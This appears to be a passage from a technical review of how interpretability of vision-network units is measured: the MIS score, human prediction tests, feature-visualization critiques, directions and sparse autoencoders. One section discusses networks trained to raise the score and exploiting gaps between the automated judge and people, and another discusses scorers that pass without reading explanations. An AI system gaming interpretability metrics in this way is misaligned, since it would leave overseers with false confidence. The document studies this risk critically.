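| Layer normalization | .86 | .39 | – | – |
| Group normalization | −.19 | −.08 | – | – |

Averaging removes the differences between layers at the same depth, so the group correlations describe the general trend but are a poor guide to any particular layer. Depth accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores between individual convolutional and linear layers (.38²), and width for about 7%. Scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. This pattern would fit the slight dips that Borowski and colleagues saw in mixed3a and mixed5b, though it is an average over hundreds of networks.

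The weak effect of width is in the direction that superposition predicts. The researchers suggest widening layers to make networks easier to interpret, but warn that width may be confounded with other properties, such as depth.

### The score during training

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed MIS after each one. The untrained network's average MIS was above 0.5, apparently because its units responded strongly to colour. After one epoch the average jumped to about 0.93, mainly because of the later layers. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose.

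The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors of colours and shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The photographs for the few units they examined, whose scores had dropped sharply, were consistent with this. Whether or not they are right, the measurements show that a high MIS does not mean a unit is useful to the network, or even that the network has been trained.

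The same score can be used to compare a sparse autoencoder's features with a layer's original channels. In a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, the autoencoder's features scored no higher than the channels. In a ResNet-50 layer that scored 0.854, the autoencoder's features scored as high as 0.922. Autoencoders may therefore help mainly where the original units are hard to predict.

### Where the stand-in may fail

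DreamSim compares whole photographs and has no information about which part of them activates the unit. For the eye unit, matching fur, muzzles and lawns all raise the similarity score. People may also rely on overall similarity, but DreamSim can use nothing else. MIS therefore wouldn't reflect any reasoning by participants about what a unit detects. Its close agreement with human scores suggests that such reasoning makes little difference in test one.

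People have also not confirmed most of the ranking of 835 networks. The whole ranking spans 11 percentage points, and the 2023 study could reliably detect a difference between two networks only if it was about 6.5 points or more. The experiment with high and low units compared only units within the same network. A small bias in DreamSim towards certain architectures could therefore reorder much of the list. Such a bias is possible because DreamSim is built from vision networks, and a unit in a related network may group photographs much as DreamSim does.

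The evidence is weaker for explanations other than natural exemplars. With feature visualizations as references, MIS correlated at .95 with human accuracy, but this figure is for network averages. The researchers did not test the score on the covering task, where it would probably perform poorly because two copies of one photograph look almost equally similar to any reference.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel anticipate some of these objections. They describe MIS as a score for a unit and an explanation method together, not for the unit alone. The formula accepts any similarity measure, so better ones can replace DreamSim, and developers could fine-tune DreamSim on human answers to this task. But MIS is already close to the noise limit for single units, so they say showing an improvement may require new human data.

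### Optimising for the score

The project web page for *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) proposes training networks to be more interpretable, arguing that "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". This would need a version of the score with usable derivatives, which the researchers leave to future work.

Training a network to raise its score could exploit differences between DreamSim's judgements and people's. Even if people also found the units easier to predict, the network as a whole might not become easier to understand. It could devote many units to plain colours, which people predict easily, and classify images mainly through combinations of units that nobody tests. The ResNet-50 after one epoch shows that a network can score high while classifying poorly.

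The researchers themselves warn that optimisation could produce networks that do very well on the metric while their decisions remain hard to understand, and that mistaking a high MIS for trustworthiness could be a safety risk.

The experiment with the 42 highest-scoring units is mildly reassuring, because choosing them from several thousand is already a form of optimisation, and human accuracy stayed high. Training would optimise much more strongly, because it can create new units instead of choosing among existing ones. Anyone who trains a network this way should afterwards test a random sample of its units with people, preferably with the covering task as well, since the training did not target it.

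### Automated scores in 2025 and 2026

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) acknowledges that MIS correlates with human results but criticises the tests it is based on, because they use single units, which are often polysemantic, and let participants answer by elimination. MIS was fitted to human answers that include some reached by elimination, so agreement with those answers can't remove the problem.

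The same paper found no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and interpretability in its six transformers. The three correlations were all negative, between −.48 and −.60, but with only six networks a correlation has to go beyond about ±.8 to be significant. The result therefore does not contradict the negative correlation in the 835 networks.

It also offers a much simpler automatic predictor, which is how much a feature's heat maps concentrate on a small area. Across the six networks, this correlated at .91 with how accurately people clicked on the feature. Local contrast predicted almost nothing about single units in the 2023 study, so the heat-map measure needs testing on individual features before anyone uses it to select them.

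Different automated scores can lead to opposite conclusions. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the raw outputs of the vision model DINO with sparse autoencoder features on photographs of birds, using two scores. MS measures how far a feature responds to a single concept. For AIS, a language model explains the feature and then predicts its activations. The raw outputs did better on MS in every layer they examined, while the autoencoder features did better on AIS.

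Other researchers use general-purpose AI models as raters. Zhou, Luo and colleagues showed four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a version of Gemini 3, sets of synthetic images for 100 features, without revealing which method had made each set. The raters described what the images in a set had in common and scored how clear it was. Both the people and the AI models gave the highest scores to the researchers' own diffusion-based method. But no rater had to predict a unit's response, and a set of images can have a clear common theme that misrepresents the unit.

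### Scores without reading the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that a program can pass automated tests of language-model features without reading the explanations, because of how researchers build the test items.

In the procedure Chen examined, a language model reads a short description of a feature and a text excerpt with some words or word fragments ("tokens") marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. He took 1,001 stored runs for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features and explanations. In 91% of the excerpts that activated a feature, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cut the excerpt around that token.

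A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating excerpts. Another rule, which only counts the marks, reached 96.9%. The language models that read the descriptions reached 83.8%.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. When he instead placed the marks in the non-activating excerpts at random, the middle-token rule fell to 88.0% and no longer won significantly more runs than the language models. The counting rule does not depend on where those marks are, so the main finding holds either way.

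These results show that a scorer could succeed without the description, but they don't show that the language models did so. In the 16 excerpts per model where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it, but 16 is too few to be conclusive. Chen also did not find that the flaw changes which features look best. For 49 features, he compared one scorer's results on the stored excerpts with its results on excerpts cut at random positions. Scores fell from 0.48 on the stored excerpts to 0.33 on the new ones, but the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.73.

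Scorers trained on flawed data are a greater worry. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the stored excerpts, and a copy given no explanations reached 83% of its score. He recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features.

### The same check for images

Both of Chen's controls work for images. MIS has a fixed formula that uses only similarities, so it can't learn a cue from the order of the photographs or their position on the screen. But the photographs themselves may contain a cue that helps across units. If busy outdoor scenes activate most units in a layer and plain backgrounds suppress them, one unit's maximal references will help answer trials about another.

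Suppose the program gets the references for a grass unit while judging the terrier and the noodles. The terrier stands on a lawn, so its Δ might be 0.12, and the noodles' might be −0.16. The difference of 0.28 gives a probability of 85%, even though the references explain the wrong unit.

Three controls would reveal how much of a score comes from such cues:

- Wrong references: give the program the references of another unit in the same layer, and average over many such pairings. Anything above 50% comes from properties that the units share.
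- Minimal references only: drop the maximal references from the formula. This measures elimination, as the control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* did with people.
- No references: apply simple rules to the queries, such as choosing the photograph with more contrast or more colour. The four rules for the covering test already do this for that task.

The controls would take almost no extra computation, because the program can store DreamSim's description of each photograph and reuse it for every comparison. Subtracting the score obtained with wrong references would also bring MIS closer to explanation utility, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines as accuracy with an explanation minus accuracy without one. MIS with no references is 50% by construction, so subtracting that baseline would only lower every score by the same amount.

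The 2024 paper reports none of these controls for its 835 networks. The controls matter most for its comparisons between networks and layers, because a general cue could be stronger in some than in others. For example, one network's MIS might fall from 0.90 to 0.70 with wrong references, while another's falls from 0.85 to 0.55. The first network has the higher MIS, but its references contribute less information about particular units.

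## What a prediction score does not establish

Comparing a score with one obtained from wrong references shows how much of it depends on the explanation. Even when the correct references produce a higher score, participants may know what drives a unit to its extremes but not how it behaves on ordinary photographs. They may also predict the unit's behavior correctly from synthetic images that the network processes quite differently from photographs. If a network spreads its features over several channels, a low score may be due to the unit rather than the explanation.

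### Extreme and ordinary images

Suppose a polysemantic unit has a maximum activation of 10. In a dataset of 50,000 photographs, 300 cats activate it at 8 to 10, 1,000 cars activate it at about 7, and the rest activate it below 4. The top 200 photographs all show cats, so an experimenter who takes the references and strongly activating queries from those 200 never shows participants a car.

Participants will reasonably conclude that the unit responds to cats. The table shows how this belief works out if they see only maximal references.

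| Queries | Activations | What the belief implies | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or noodles | 9 and −1 | Cat | 100% |
| Car or tree | 7 and 1 | No clear choice | 50% |
| Car or fox | 7 and 3 | Fox | 0% |

These participants score 100% on the extreme pairs, but if half of the middling pairs contain a tree and half a fox, they score 25% on those. The middling pairs aren't unusual either, since the image at rank 500, the 99th percentile of this dataset, is a car. In the 2023 study of nine networks, accuracy fell sharply on less extreme queries, though units like this one are only one possible cause.

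In a single photograph, a stronger activation has a larger effect on the next layer, which is an argument for using extreme queries. Over the whole dataset, however, the cars contribute about 1,000 × 7 = 7,000 to the unit's activation and the cats only about 300 × 9 = 2,700.

A better reply is that the experimenter can choose better references. Nine photographs drawn at random from the top 1,300 would include about seven cars. Showing nine from the very top and nine from around the 99th percentile would reveal both responses. A test with queries from both ranges would then be fair.

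*Feature Accentuation* (2024) tested people on unusual images that activate a feature strongly but produce a different pattern of activity in its layer from the feature's top photographs. For each unusual image, participants saw two others that resembled it in the network's activations and chose which one activated the feature strongly. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the feature's top photographs, and 58.4% with a version of the unusual image that a program had altered to activate the feature more.

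The paper reports a significant advantage for the altered images (p = .021), but this is hard to reconcile with a gap of 2.5 points and standard errors of about five points. The 55.9% is more relevant here because top photographs, which give about 80% accuracy or more in the usual task, hardly helped people predict strong responses of an unusual kind. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so this figure does not apply to ordinary photographs in general.

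Automatic labels can have the same gap. Network Dissection takes the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and finds the concept whose outlined areas overlap them best. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) adds a measure of how many of the images containing the concept make the unit respond strongly where the concept appears. This exposes a label that fits only some examples of a concept. But the measure uses the same threshold. In the invented dataset, the top 0.5% is 250 photographs of cats, and "car" scores zero if the threshold is above 7.

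### Whether the network processes synthetic images like photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a separate doubt about synthetic references in *Don't trust your eyes*, arguing that a feature visualization may have little to do with how a unit processes photographs. They showed that somebody with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified network.

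Their check uses the class outputs of InceptionV1, because everybody knows what a class output should respond to. If a synthetic cat shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate much the same channels on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pair:

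- two photographs of the same class (*ρ*_same), the most similarity one could hope for
- two photographs of different classes (*ρ*_diff), the similarity of unrelated images
- a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class (*ρ*_syn)

They put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = (ρ_syn − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

For example, if the correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the result would be 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1, and the synthetic image would be barely closer to photographs of its class than an unrelated photograph is.

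The measured similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may differ from photographs in simple edges and textures, but point out that the middle layers supposedly detect parts of objects, which a good visualization should share with photographs. They conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

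That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The check covered one network, one way of making images, and no hidden units. It also compared whole layers, including channels that don't influence the class in question. Photographs of cats often include sofas and carpets. A synthetic image of a cat may rightly omit them, but this lowers the correlation. A fairer check would weight each channel by its relevance to the unit, much as VITAL does when it makes its images.

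An experimenter could adapt the check to a hidden unit by using the unit's top photographs in place of a class and comparing only the layers before the unit. This would work poorly for units in mixed3a, which have few layers before them, and for polysemantic units. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, for example, its top photographs have little in common, so *ρ*_same would be close to *ρ*_diff.

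This check does not contradict the prediction tests, in which people with synthetic references did better than guessing. The check concerns how the network processes a synthetic image, while a participant's answer depends on what the image looks like to a person. For example, a participant who sees whiskers in a synthetic image can correctly choose the photograph of a cat, even if the network responded strongly to the synthetic image mostly because of its fine texture.

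### Synthetic images that start from a photograph

Researchers have replied with methods that keep the synthetic image close to natural activity. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph *x*₀ instead of noise, and maximises

E_τ[s(τ(x)) − λ · ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖]

where *s* is the feature's activation, *τ* is a random crop with added noise, *h* is the list of activations in an early layer and *λ* sets the penalty for departing from the photograph. If *λ* is zero, the image drifts towards an ordinary feature visualization. If *λ* is very large, almost nothing changes.

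With a moderate *λ*, the images passed the check easily. Averaged over the layers, they correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another. This is partly because the method starts from a photograph and penalises unnatural activations. Still, the result shows that a synthetic image can produce strong activation without taking an unnatural path through the network.

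However, starting from a photograph creates a new risk. When the program maximises "school bus" from a photograph of an iguana, it changes the picture a great deal, and a viewer may think the network saw something like a bus in the original photograph. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing the changes only where a saliency map marks the original photograph as important to the feature. These maps must share a brightness scale across many images, so that a photograph with nothing relevant in it can stay unchanged.

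### What a maximum says about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a user could infer from a perfect feature visualization. They treat a unit as a function *f* that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the images with the highest and lowest activations, is told both activations, and must predict *f*(*x*) for a new image *x*.

A user who knows nothing else can guess the midpoint between the two activations and be wrong by at most half the range. The main theorem shows that no rule for using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, another unit of the same general kind has the same highest and lowest images, and the rule's largest error on that unit is at least half the range. The table summarises what different assumptions about the unit would allow.

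| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict the activation, at least approximately? | Can the user tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| There is a known limit on how fast it changes | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
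| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, about the simplest unit one could wish for. Two inputs are enough to defeat the user. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and compare

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions *f* and *g* both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualizations are identical. But at (1, 0), *f* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1. If a linear function had only one input, its values at the minimum and maximum would determine it completely.

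The cat-and-car unit has the same problem. A second unit could be most and least activated by the same images and not respond to cars at all. Natural exemplars have this problem too, because they also show only the extremes of the unit's function, and a few more examples would not remove the uncertainty about an arbitrary function.

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed for all units, but it does not describe typical ones. Its second unit can be as contrived as necessary, whereas training produces particular kinds of unit, and photographs are a tiny part of all possible images. People do predict many real units well. A prediction test is a sensible response to the theorem because it measures how well people predict a unit, which nobody can guarantee in advance. The result holds for queries like those in the test, and the theorem does not justify extending it to others.

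Geirhos and colleagues think researchers should keep using feature visualization, but to find hypotheses rather than to confirm them. They recommend always combining it with dataset examples and other methods, and running their check on any new way of making the images.

### Combinations of channels

Every test so far has taken the unit as given. Suppose instead that a layer has three channels, A, B and C, and that the network represents each feature with two of them:

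| Photograph | A | B | C | A + B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Car | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each channel responds to two unrelated things, so an accurate explanation of any one channel would seem incoherent. The weighted combination of channels in the last column responds only to cats. Researchers call such a combination a direction, and a single channel is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. With superposition, no set of directions separates all the features perfectly.

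Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for directions that are easier to interpret than channels. They recorded every channel's average activation for each of many images, used K-means clustering to group images with similar activations, and took each group's centre as a direction. To score a direction, they used LPIPS, one of the older similarity programs, to measure how similar its five most strongly activating images were.

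The directions scored higher on this measure than the 256 individual channels in an early layer of a ResNet-50 and the features of a sparse autoencoder. They were also more predictable at every level of difficulty in a simulated version of test one, including with less extreme queries. The gain was largest when the simulated participant compared colours and smallest when it compared categories. Klindt and colleagues also summed pairs of channels. Most sums were harder to interpret than the more interpretable of the two channels, but many were easier.

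No person judged these directions, though. Klindt and colleagues used human answers from the 2023 study only to check the similarity program, which predicted people's choices moderately well in early layers (an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance) and worse in later ones. The way the method finds directions also raises their scores to some extent, because it groups images that the network treats alike, and the score measures whether the top images look alike. The directions scored higher than the channels even in untrained networks, so part of their advantage does not come from learned features.

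### Directions tested on people

Human evidence came from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, who ran three online experiments with 481 participants. They began with 80 channels from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16. For each channel, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and split the whole layer's activations for them into ten patterns, using non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates each photograph's activations as a sum of patterns,

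a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀d₁₀

where each *d* is a list of channel weights, each *z* says how strongly that pattern is present, and none of the numbers can be negative. In the example above, the patterns would be (1, 1, 0) for cats, (1, 0, 1) for cars and (0, 1, 1) for balls. The researchers kept the pattern that was most often the strongest among the 300 photographs. One group of participants then did test one with natural exemplars for the channels, and another did it with exemplars for the patterns.

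In the second and third experiments, the researchers also made it harder to answer by elimination. They chose minimal references with the same ImageNet labels as the maximal ones, or labels from the same broader category.

| Experiment | Network | Matched categories | Channels | Patterns | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| II | ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
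| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

All three differences were significant. Matching the categories did not remove the patterns' advantage, although the researchers say the matching only partly solved the problem. People also did better with patterns from later layers (correlations of .35 and .38 with depth). The corresponding correlations for channels were weaker and not significant after correction.

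Some of the gap follows from how the researchers chose the patterns. If a channel responds to a mixture of cats and cars, and the researchers keep only the more common pattern, that pattern will be easier to recognise than the mixture. Explaining only the cats also leaves the channel's response to cars unexplained. Colin and colleagues did check that the patterns mattered to the network, using a gradient-based measure. The patterns influenced the network's class scores about as much as the matching channels did in ResNet-50, and slightly more in VGG16. The researchers have not yet tested patterns from a factorization of a layer's activations for all images.

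These results support the complaint about units. A different choice of unit raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points, with the same task, the same kind of reference and a closely related quantity to predict. A low score for a channel is therefore weak evidence that natural exemplars are a poor explanation. People could still predict single channels, though, with scores between 76% and 79%, far above guessing.

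### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also represent activations as a sum of patterns, but they usually learn thousands of patterns for a whole layer. The clicking task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* and Chiaburu and colleagues' study of branches and water both tested such patterns with human participants.

People did better than chance in both studies, which shows that they can understand some autoencoder features in vision transformers. But neither study had a group do the same task with the original units, so the results don't show whether the features are easier to predict than the units they replace. For convolutional networks, the experiments with matrix factorization are the closest substitute for that comparison.

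An experimenter who replaces channels with autoencoder features still needs a prediction test. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately with few active features, and Chiaburu and colleagues point out that neither property guarantees a feature that makes sense to people. They compared the usual quality measures with AIS, the prediction test in which a language model replaces the participants and works from captions of small patches of each photograph. The usual measures agreed neither with AIS nor with one another.

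### Finding faults and comparing networks

Many people want explanations to help them find out what is wrong with a network, and how accurately people predict a unit is a poor measure of whether an explanation does that. Participants might predict a snow detector's activity correctly in 95% of trials without anybody knowing whether the network uses snow to recognise wolves. One can test this by setting the snow unit to zero and seeing whether the score for "wolf" falls. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about example images, which can look coherent even if the feature has no causal influence on the network's output.

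*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes that people should be able to understand an explanation, test it in controlled experiments and use it to change the network's behaviour. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses an intervention to produce the explanation. The network receives a blank white image, a program increases one feature's activation, and a language model connected to the network describes what appears to be in the image. This avoids the incidental content of photographs, but the description still needs testing.

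Feature accentuation has produced some plausible diagnoses of mistakes. When a network labelled a barber's shop as a truck, exaggerating the "truck" response made the shop's wrinkled curtain look like the side of a truck. In another example, arrows with orange tips became a chainsaw. These are selected examples, and participants in the experiment were not asked to find faults. A proper test would involve planting known faults in some networks, leaving others sound, giving people the explanations, and counting both the faults they find and those they report in sound networks.

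Published average scores are also an unreliable basis for choosing between networks. Colin and colleagues found no significant difference between VGG16 and ResNet-50 when people judged channels (77.1% and 76.2%), but people scored higher on ResNet-50 when they judged patterns (85.1% against 81.5%, p = .016). The researchers attribute this to stronger superposition in ResNet-50, whose patterns were spread over more channels. However, their test treats the 80 units from each network as fixed. If units vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the 2023 pilot study, the choice of units alone gives the difference a margin of error of about ±4.6 points, which is larger than the measured difference of 3.6.

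An average over random units also gives the same weight to a unit the network barely uses as to one that decides many classifications. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reduces this problem by starting from the same 559 photographs for every network and testing the three features that contributed most to each photograph's classification. The larger supervised transformer's features were more predictable than those of any of the four general-purpose networks of similar size. The test covered only the final layer of each network, so the ranking could differ in the layers where a particular fault arises.
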